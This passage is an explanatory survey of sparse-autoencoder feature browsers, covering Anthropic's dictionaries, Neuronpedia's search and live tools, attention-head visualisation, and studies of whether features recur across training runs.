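The first two codes rebuild the vector exactly, but the second has a higher loss because it also uses the recipes feature, so training favours the shorter code. The third code has the lowest loss, although it rebuilds the vector slightly wrong. Autoencoders trained this way therefore tend to output activations that are too low, a bias known as shrinkage. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's follow-up on a much larger model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) say they believe shrinkage does significant harm.

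The autoencoder's loss does not include what the model goes on to predict, so a feature's effect on the output gives evidence about the feature that was not used in training.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries, or lists of features, ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, using the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. The features in the browser don't account for the remaining 21 percent. With the largest dictionary, the model kept 94.5 percent.

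### What is on a feature page

Anthropic's browser covers the features of 90 dictionaries. Each feature has an address such as A/1/3450, where A is the model, 1 is the autoencoder and 3450 is the feature, so a link identifies both the dictionary and the feature.

A feature's page shows its top-activating examples, with an orange background on the tokens where the feature is active. It also shows samples from lower levels of activation. The team had concentrated on top examples in earlier work and came to see this as a weakness. A histogram counts the tokens at each activation strength, which gives an idea of how much of the feature's activity the top examples leave out.

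Underlines in the examples show how the model's predictions changed when the researchers ran the text again with the feature ablated, or set to zero. A blue underline marks a token the feature had helped the model predict, and a red one marks a token it had made harder to predict. The underline often comes just after the highlighted token, because a feature that is active on one token affects the prediction of the next.

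The page also lists the output tokens that the feature makes more likely and less likely. These come from the model's weights, without any text. The score for a token t is approximately

d · W · u_t,

where d is the feature's direction, W holds the weights that carry the layer's activations out of the layer, and u_t holds the output weights for t. The approximation is good here because only a normalisation step and the output weights come after the layer. In a deeper model, later layers can change the effect, so such a list is a weaker guide.

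Visitors can also start from any of 25 text samples and see every feature active on each token, or start from a UMAP plot of two dictionaries. They can sort the features at random to get an unbiased impression.

One set of pages is a control, showing features from an autoencoder that the team trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of these features respond to a single token, such as "nature", and the team could not make much sense of the others. The method therefore does not produce readable pages from every network that processes text.

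### Checking a feature for Arabic script

Judging by its examples, feature A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Persian and Urdu share. Bricken and colleagues split this claim into specificity (text that activates the feature is usually in Arabic script) and sensitivity (text in Arabic script usually activates the feature). Huang and colleagues split the claims made by neuron labels in much the same way.

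To measure either one, the team needed a way to recognise Arabic script without using the feature. Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a program can give any string s the score

log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)],

which is positive if s is more likely in Arabic script than in text generally.

Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature are. That share rises to 98 percent for activations above 5 and falls to 25 percent where the feature is barely active. A visitor who reads only the top examples will see almost nothing but Arabic script and won't learn that most of the weakest activations are on other tokens. The test may account for part of this, because it counts punctuation and other shared characters as non-Arabic. Weak activations also have less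 effect on the output than strong ones.

Top examples can't be used to measure sensitivity, because they include only text on which the feature is active. A random sample included five places where A/1/3450 was inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", and another feature, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. When the model splits an Arabic character into several tokens, A/1/3450 usually activates only on the last of them, while A/1/3399 activates on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between A/1/3450's activation and the test for Arabic script was 0.74. "Arabic script" is therefore a reasonable label, but it describes the group of features better than it describes any single feature.

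The test itself can also lower a feature's score. The team's test for a DNA feature required strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. A feature that responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38 with its test. The team believes this is mostly because the test also accepted hexadecimal numbers, for which the dictionary has a separate feature.

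The feature's effects on the output agree with the label. The tokens that A/1/3450 makes more likely are mainly Arabic characters and pieces of them. When the team set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting text in Arabic script. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest recorded activation, and the text it generated fitted the label.

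Someone browsing neurons would almost certainly have missed the Arabic-script feature. Its direction has a coefficient of at least 0.1 on 27 different neurons. The team searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one, on a neuron whose other examples were nearly all in English.

### A catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They took activations from halfway through the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and trained three autoencoders of different sizes:

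| Features in the dictionary | Share of dead features | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A feature counts as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, though a feature for something extremely rare could look dead in a sample of that size. Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token. The rebuilt vectors account for at least 65 percent of the variance in the real ones, so up to 35 percent may have no features to explain it.

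Neighbourhood maps show which features have similar directions. The closest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353, include features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. An immunology feature has clusters nearby for particular diseases, vaccines and organs, with a cluster for legal and social immunity well apart from them. The team measured closeness by the angle between directions in the model's own activation space, so a list of neighbours avoids the distortions of a flat map. Readers can also use the maps to compare dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, while the largest has eleven. The smallest also lacks the earthquake features that both larger dictionaries have nearby.

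The team also measured how complete the catalogue was. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any of the labels specifically indicated the concept. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

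Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often its name occurred in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept was more likely than not to have a feature if it occurred at least about once in N tokens, where N is the number of live features, roughly 12 million for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. A search may find nothing because the concept is too rare, or because the model represents it with a combination of features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

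Sorting features by activation can hide the ones that matter most to an answer. To complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model has to get from Bryant to California and then to Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn, and the five with the largest effects included features for Bryant, California, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. By activation, the Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no such intermediate steps.

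"Scaling Monosemanticity" also tested features by steering. Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation made Claude describe itself as the bridge. The feature's label was based only on what activates it, so this result is good additional evidence that the feature is related to the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because steering usually produced interesting results only at activations outside the natural range.

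### Hand-picked and random features

The Golden Gate Bridge feature was one of four that Templeton and colleagues chose because they were easy to interpret. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the label fitted about 1,000 activating passages, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The labels fitted passages with strong activations very well. The bridge feature also activated, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure activated more weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

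The team warns that these four features are not representative. A few excellent pages are weak evidence about the rest of a dictionary this large. Even if only one live feature in a hundred were as clear as the bridge feature, the largest dictionary would contain about 120,000 such features.

For a fairer picture, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude labeled both and used the labels to predict activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for features on average. Random features were also more specific than neurons. When the team inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. These comparisons show that the average feature is easier to interpret than the average neuron, but not that it is as clear as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

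Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison with a human rater. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The maximum score was 14 points: 3 for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the output tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. To avoid relying only on the examples with the strongest activations, he judged samples from 412 intervals across the full activation range of 162 features and neurons.

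The median range for a feature scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. Higher ranges fitted his interpretations better than lower ones. Jermyn, a member of the team, was the only rater, but a 12-point gap is too large to attribute to his taste.

An automatic test of the same features gave a less favorable result. Claude was given the label of a feature or neuron and had to decide whether that feature or neuron makes a given token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A label can evidently be a good description of the text that activates a feature but a mediocre guide to the feature's effect on the output.

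Before drawing the random sample they rated, Bricken and colleagues removed 168 dead features and 292 that were active on less than one token in a million, together 11 percent of the dictionary. Almost none of the very rare features they had looked at were interpretable, and they think these are an artefact of training. The exclusion is sensible, but a visitor who opens random pages from the full list should expect the features to be less interpretable on average than the ratings suggest.

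### What outsiders could check

Interpreting a feature can depend heavily on access to the model, because new inputs may be needed to test what the feature responds to. The team studying Claude 3 Sonnet noticed that feature 1M/1013764 was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python code. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and it was active there too. To check whether it responded to typing errors in general, they misspelt the word in an English sentence, and it was inactive. It was also active on code that divides by zero but has no spelling mistake. They concluded that it responds to many kinds of error in code.

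Outsiders could not repeat this, because Claude is proprietary. They could check a feature's label against its top examples and a random selection at other activation strengths, but they could not enter a new sentence or set the feature to zero. The examples also come from public datasets, which contain none of the conversations between a person and an assistant that Anthropic used to finish training the model. A page may therefore omit the kind of text that the model handles most.

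The smaller 2023 model was easier to follow up on. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda reports that the paper's core results seem to hold for another one-layer model. He also released two trained autoencoders with a tutorial. More than half of his features were very rarely active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which he could not interpret. A browser with a page for each of these rare features would have contained mostly duplicate pages.

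In June 2024, OpenAI published a viewer for features from a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents. OpenAI released its autoencoders for the much older GPT-2 but not the one for GPT-4, so people could run their own text and change the activations only with GPT-2. For GPT-4, they could only read and judge the examples in the viewer.

Later in 2024, two releases made this possible for newer models. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, has more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. Llama Scope has 256 autoencoders for the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, each with roughly 32,000 or 128,000 features. Anyone can download the weights of both the autoencoders and the models, so readers can sample features at random instead of relying on the developers' choice, look for text that fits a label but leaves the feature inactive, or measure what changes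 when a feature is set to zero. The weights don't include explanations of what each feature responds to, but Neuronpedia hosts pages and labels for both collections.

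## Neuronpedia and search across millions of features, 2023 to 2026

Neuronpedia began as a game and later became a research database. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's labelling data and code together with passages from Neuroscope. Players wrote labels for neurons, and a language model scored them. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, describes a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, whose players submitted over 10,000 labels. Half of these scored higher than GPT-4's, so by that measure the players were about as good as GPT-4, though most of GPT-4's labels had scored badly.

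Lin had hoped to use the labels to train models that could explain neurons, but he decided that the game helped with only one part of one research question. In early 2024, under the direction of the researcher Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia dropped the game and began to host other people's sparse autoencoders. In March 2024 it added an API that lets programs fetch the data and run experiments. Neuronpedia calls the API the first of its kind. A year later Lin published the site's code and data. The data covered 11 models and included more than 60 million features and similar vectors, 50 million labels and 3 billion recorded activations.

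By autumn 2026 Neuronpedia offered more than five terabytes of data and a search over 50 million features. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. The search covers fewer features than Lin counted in 2025, perhaps because it leaves out features without labels.

### An address with four parts

Neuronpedia includes a feature's model, layer, autoencoder and index in its address. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the example GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB for the autoencoder that Joseph Bloom (JB) trained on the residual stream (RES) of GPT-2 Small at layer 9. The part after the @ is the source, and adding an index gives the address of one feature. Bloom's autoencoders for all 12 layers make up a set. A release contains one or more sets and usually accompanies a paper.

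A single feature's page on Neuronpedia can show more than one interpretation. Feature 9246 in source 8-RES-JB has two automatic labels, "phrases related to the act of searching or looking for something" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "instances of the word 'search' and its variations" from GPT-4o mini. The sentence "She looked everywhere for her keys" fits the first label but not the second. A visitor can run the sentence through the model to see whether the feature is active.

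Pages also list the text from which their examples come. For a feature of Llama-3.1-8B, Neuronpedia used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that is active on one token in a million would have about three active tokens in that sample, so its "top" examples would be all of its activations there. Other sources take their examples from other datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset, so a difference between two pages may come from the text rather than the features.

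Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page shows the model's neurons, a set of features from Goodfire and a panel for attention heads side by side. This resembles the stacked tracks of a genome browser, but the lists can be aligned only by layer. Someone who finds a neuron and a feature in layer 50 has to compare their activations or directions to learn whether they are related.

### One query, two searches

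Neuronpedia's label search uses a language model to convert the visitor's query and every label into vectors, then ranks the features by how similar their labels' vectors are to the query's. A search for "lawsuit" can therefore find a feature labelled "court proceedings". The other search runs text through the model being studied and the autoencoder, then ranks the features that the text activates.

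Neuronpedia's documentation includes an example search on a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the visitor selects the two words of the title, the site ranks features by the sum of their activations on those words, and the top result is a feature that activates on "Great". Ranking by sum can put a feature that activates strongly on one word above a feature that activates moderately on both. For example, a feature with activations of 9 and 0 would rank above a feature for the novel with 4 on each word.

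The word "plant" shows what each search can miss. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines feature 983 in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, automatically labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory. Suppose a researcher wants to find features that are active when the model processes text about factories. She searches the labels for "factory", then runs the sentence "The plant makes tyres for lorries". Only feature 983 in the table is real.

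| Feature | Label search for "factory" | Running the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 983, with a botanical label | Probably missed | Found, on "plant" |
| Active on the word "factory", accurately labelled | Found | Missed, because the word doesn't occur |
| Active on "plant" in industrial contexts, no label | Missed | Found |
| Active on "makes", labelled "manufacturing verbs" | Probably found | Found, though it may respond to any use of "makes" |

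Running more sentences about factories would find some of the features that the sentence missed. Poor labels are harder to work around. In 2025, feature 9 of an OpenAI autoencoder for GPT-2 Small had no label on Neuronpedia, so a label search could not find it. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a page about one labelling method, lists a Gemma 3 feature whose label is a prompt heading followed by a string of tokens. Ambiguous queries can also return unwanted features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "fox" across the layers of Gemma-2-2B kept returning features related to Fox News.

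Searching for features by running text through a model requires a server that hosts the model, which Neuronpedia doesn't always provide. Its *Gemma-2-9B* page has carried a notice that this search is not enabled, so visitors could search only the labels.

In April 2025 Lin added a version of the text search that lists the top features for each token separately and can filter out features that are active on too much text. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) used it to look for a feature that responds to words beginning with z. He entered several such words and relaxed the filter, because a general feature should be active more often than one for "zebra" and a strict filter could hide it. He found a candidate and tested it through the API on 427 Scrabble words beginning with z, and it was active on all of them.

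The test included many words that were not used in the search, but it measured only sensitivity. A feature that is active on every English word would also pass, and Lin gives no results for words that begin with other letters. Among 50 million features, some will match a query by chance.

### Stored pages and live instruments

A feature page shows every visitor the same stored examples, but many of the tools Neuronpedia has added produce a new result for each visitor. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a single program that runs most of these live tools.

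| Part of the site | Stored in advance | Computed on request |
|---|---|---|
| Feature pages, including Gemma Scope 2 | Examples, statistics, output tokens, labels | Activations on new text, where a server is available |
| Steering | Feature directions | Changed output |
| Attribution graphs | Example graphs | A graph for a new prompt |
| HeadVis | Attention patterns and metrics for each head | Further analyses, if someone connects a server |
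| Jacobian Lens | None | A reading for each token |
| Natural language autoencoders | None | A description of an activation vector |

A reader who wants to check a live result needs the prompt and the settings as well as the link. Steering is a simple case. The site adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activation vector = old activation vector + strength × feature direction

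The visitor chooses the strength, and can also fix the random seed, so that someone else can repeat the run.

Gemma Scope 2, a database from Google DeepMind, extends the earlier Gemma Scope collection to the Gemma 3 models and includes transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that uses a few features to predict the output of an MLP layer (the part of a language model that contains the neurons) from its input. An autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder's features also describe what the layer does to them.

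A feature's label on a Gemma Scope 2 page can still be a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output. On Neuronpedia, a feature labelled "documentation links and related topics" makes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" more likely but "documentation" less likely. That would make sense if the feature is active just after the word "documentation" and before a list of headings. A visitor who steered with the feature and expected more mentions of documentation might wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

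Attribution graphs use transcoders to show how a model processes a single prompt. The program that draws a graph replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and keeps the attention between tokens as it was on that prompt. It then estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. As in Activation Atlas, it multiplies each activation by the rate at which that activation affects the target. The result is the weight of an arrow in the graph. The program removes the weakest parts because a full graph would be unreadable.

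One of Neuronpedia's example graphs shows how Gemma-2-2B arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A path through features for Texas suggests that the model first identifies the state. Templeton and colleagues looked for a similar step in Claude by setting features to zero one at a time, which measures their effects directly. A graph estimates all the effects at once, but it uses a substitute model that never matches the original exactly. To test the Texas step, a researcher still has to suppress those features in Gemma itself and see whether the answer changes.

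Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partial accounts of the steps a model takes. For example, a graph can show that attention moved information from one token to another without explaining why. Neuronpedia now also offers graphs from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, that break attention down into interpretable parts.

The Jacobian Lens, based on work by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, lists the concepts that Neuronpedia says a model "holds in mind" at each token. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which small changes in one set of numbers change another. The lens presumably uses these rates to connect activations in the middle of the model with the words they make more likely later on. Saying that a model holds a concept in mind is a much stronger claim than saying that its activations make certain words more likely. Neuronpedia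 announced an improved version, J++ Lens, in *The Residual Stream* in October 2026.

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English. One model, the activation verbaliser, writes the text, and another, the activation reconstructor, scores it by trying to rebuild the vector from it. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn that these models can confabulate, or write descriptions that are wrong. A text with false details could still score well if it contains enough correct information to rebuild the vector and the reconstructor ignores the false details.

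At its launch in May 2026, the tool covered one layer each of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. API users could send 120 requests an hour for up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. That is enough to study a few conversations closely but far too little to survey a dataset.

Lin and Chanin also gave the verbaliser feature directions instead of activation vectors, and sometimes got labels that fitted the features' top passages. They say they have no idea why this works. Such labels would be a useful independent check, because the verbaliser receives only the vector, not the passages. They also tried to score ordinary labels by having the reconstructor turn each one into a vector, but the result almost never resembled the feature's direction. Comparing the label with the verbaliser's text worked better, especially when they used only the last paragraph of that text, a method they call extremely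 hacky.

### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between tokens, so a list of highlighted words can't describe it. For each token, the head computes a query and compares it with a key for that token and every earlier one. Better matches get larger attention weights, which add up to 1. The head then copies information from the tokens it attends to, in proportion to the weights. A page for a head therefore has to show pairs of tokens, why they match, and what the head copies.

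HeadVis, developed at Anthropic, colours each token in a passage by its strongest attention weight. Hovering over a token shows which others it attends to. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, used Neuronpedia's version on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers of 8 attention heads each. They sorted the 192 heads by induction score to find an interesting one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, the head attends to B. In their example, a beetle's Latin name occurs several times, and the head attends to the token that came next in the previous copy.

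Sorting by a metric finds only what somebody has thought to measure. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head works like an induction head but matches the sound at the end of a line instead of the same token. The induction score counts only exact repetitions, so it is a poor way to find such heads.

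Luger and colleagues already knew that another head measures the width of a line of text. While browsing more passages, they noticed that it also attends between the pieces of long words and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". They plotted the head's activations along the directions of greatest variation, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. They treat such plots as a way to generate hypotheses, because a large difference on the plot may not affect the head's attention.

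They changed the year in a fixed prompt and measured the head's attention each time. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Nothing in the passages or attributions had suggested the cutoff at 1986.

An attention head that dealt with places was harder to understand. Its top passages were full of place names, but the team could not work out the rule from them. They formed a hypothesis by typing in their own sentences, then tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 percent of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

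The team rechecked the passages against this rule and found that many still didn't clearly fit. In one about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The top pair of features behind this was one for Ivory Coast and one for Zambia, and an earlier head had put the Zambian feature on the "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27, which supports the rule but also suggests something particular to Ivory Coast accounts for much of the original weight.

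Someone reading this head's stored passages would probably have labelled it "places" and stopped there. The team went further using two tools, one for typing in new sentences and one for ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The version of HeadVis that Anthropic released doesn't include either tool.

### Three answers to the problem of overview

Looking at 50 million features for one minute each would take a person 95 years without a break. Three research groups have built tools to help people decide which features to look at.

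ConceptViz takes a word as a query, compares it with Neuronpedia's labels for 16,384 features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and suggests which layer to explore. To choose the layer, it takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 features whose labels match best, ranks the layers in each group by how many features they contribute, and averages each layer's three ranks. The user then explores that layer's features on a map, tests them on new text and uses them to steer the model.

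One display in ConceptViz helps users find bad labels. It plots each example passage by how strongly it activates the feature and how well its meaning matches the label. If the label is good, the passages lie near the diagonal. A passage that activates the feature strongly but doesn't match the label lies far from the diagonal. The user in Li and colleagues' case found a passage about a factory this way when examining feature 983. Steering was less informative in that case because the prompt was about the most beautiful garden in the world, so the model would have written about plants even without steering.

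Twelve computer-science students tried ConceptViz. They had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their own. Their average ratings of the system were between 4.33 and 4.67 on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues didn't compare ConceptViz with another tool, and the ratings don't show whether the students chose good features. The study supports the claim that people like working this way, but it doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes.

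Yan and colleagues start from a list of concepts instead of a single word. One of their lists has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. For every layer, their tool fetches only the features whose labels are similar enough to one of the concepts. This reduces clutter, but it can also hide a relevant feature whose label is wrong.

For the remaining features, they supplement the usual UMAP map with a network that avoids some of the distortions of flattening. Their program covers the features with overlapping balls in the original high-dimensional space. Each ball becomes a point in the network, and a line joins two points if their balls share a feature. One ball, on the border between food and animals, contains features for sugar, honey and bees.

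Such a border could be real, but which balls overlap depends on their radius. With a larger radius, almost any two concepts have a path between them. Yan and colleagues trace a path from computer science to mathematics and take it as evidence of how the model relates the two fields. The evidence would be stronger if the path remained when the radius changed, or if paths between unrelated fields were clearly longer. They present examples but no user study.

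*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which lets users browse features without entering a query. It covers 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini labelled each feature from its 16 top passages, and the program places the labels on a map with several levels. The top level shows a small number of representative features, chosen by random walks between neighbours, and users can select one to see the features around it.

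Their case study finds a group of punctuation features that includes a feature for dashes and list markers that could easily be missed in a general overview. A label search wouldn't lead someone to this kind of feature unless they had already thought of dashes. They did not run a user study either.

Another group in Concept Explorer may consist at least partly of features that GPT-5 mini mislabelled. Marcílio-Jr and Eler describe the group as containing features for symbols and interface markers, including placeholders made of double angle brackets. But their prompt to GPT-5 mini used double angle brackets to mark the active tokens. One of the resulting labels describes "short interface/command tokens highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The model probably took this markup from the prompt and not from the passages. Labelling the features again with a different marker would show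 how many still belong in the group.

ConceptViz has the same weakness because it also arranges features by the meaning of their labels. Neighbours on either map have similar labels, but their directions in the model may be unrelated. Yan and colleagues use labels only to select features, then compare the directions themselves. That is the better basis for a map for someone studying the model, although the labels still determine which features appear on it. Concept Explorer also treats isolated points as likely rare features, but isolation shows only that the label is unusual, and a feature with an unusual label may be active on every page of text.

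### One small team and the models it can run

Neuronpedia's data would be difficult to replace, and Lin and a few collaborators at Decode Research, the organisation behind the site, do most of the upkeep. In 2025 Lin said the team's engineering time was the bottleneck for new collaborations, and that this was one reason for publishing the code. Three weeks later he wrote that setting up the code for development was, "in a word, crap". The code and data have a permissive licence, so someone else could restore the database if the site closed, but the live tools would also need a team to run the servers.

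The site has relied on grants since its early days. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* thanks the staff of Manifund, a charitable funding platform, as Neuronpedia's first donors. A separate request on Manifund was for computing time for feature pages, and Neel Nanda expected to fund part of it. Neuronpedia's current list of supporters also includes Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic.

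Anthropic or its fellowship programme supplied five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features on its home page. This gives one company considerable influence over which methods outsiders try first, though the site also hosts AxBench, a Stanford project whose title includes the claim that simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. Maintenance is a more practical problem, because *headvis*, Anthropic's public code for HeadVis, carries a notice that nobody maintains it. Neuronpedia is therefore responsible for any repairs to its own version.

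Neuronpedia can host only models whose weights are public. Its roughly 40 models include versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Olmo and GPT-2, but not Claude, although Anthropic invented several of the tools while studying Claude. Outsiders can view some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads and a few stored analyses in a separate demonstration of HeadVis.

Even for models on the list, coverage may be limited. In June 2026 Lin and Chanin listed 14 new autoencoders, each for a single layer of a different model. The one for Qwen3-32B covers layer 32, so searching it can't return a feature that the model uses only in its early layers, however good the labels are.

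## Do feature pages describe real parts of the model? Tests from 2024 to 2026

Every sparse-autoencoder feature on Neuronpedia comes from one training run, for which somebody chose the autoencoder's size, design and training text. If another run on the same layer produces different features, a feature's page may reflect the run as much as the model. Researchers have tested this by repeating runs, changing the autoencoder's size, comparing features with simple classifiers and training autoencoders on untrained networks.

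### Same data, different seed

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The autoencoders differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

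They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They paired off the features of the two dictionaries to make the average similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold, an angle of about 45 degrees, is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions almost always have a similarity within 0.1 of zero.

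By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in each had no match in the other eight.

Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared features are also interpretable. One is labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary has a similarity of 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer words. A browser built from one run will therefore lack some interpretable features that another run would have found.

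An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attributed the difference to that paper's smaller dictionaries and its use of ReLU autoencoders, an older design that uses the penalty on activations described above. Many newer autoencoders are TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU dictionaries overlap more across seeds than TopK dictionaries do.

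They also learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. The shared seed may explain some of the agreement when features match across two Gemma Scope layers.

### Which features come back

A single percentage for a whole dictionary doesn't help someone looking at one feature's page. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a feature whose direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

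The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs. This is much more encouraging than the earlier figures, but the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and matching depended only on the decoder's direction. Just over half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent or fewer.

The autoencoder's design makes a large difference. JumpReLU, in the table below, gives each feature its own learned threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

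| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more stable types rebuild the activations less accurately. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

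Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction. They are active less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones, and GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88 percent accuracy. A label about a fragment of a word is therefore some reason to suspect that another run would not have produced that feature.

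A feature may correspond to something in the model and still fail to come back in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues think this happens with many unstable features because different runs divide up much the same part of the activation space in different ways. They made artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane came back only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that the explanation could work, but the team does not claim that it covers every unstable feature in a real model.

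On this account, an unstable feature's page describes an arbitrarily chosen grid line in a real region. As a partial remedy, the team pools features from several runs and starts a new dictionary from those that recur most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

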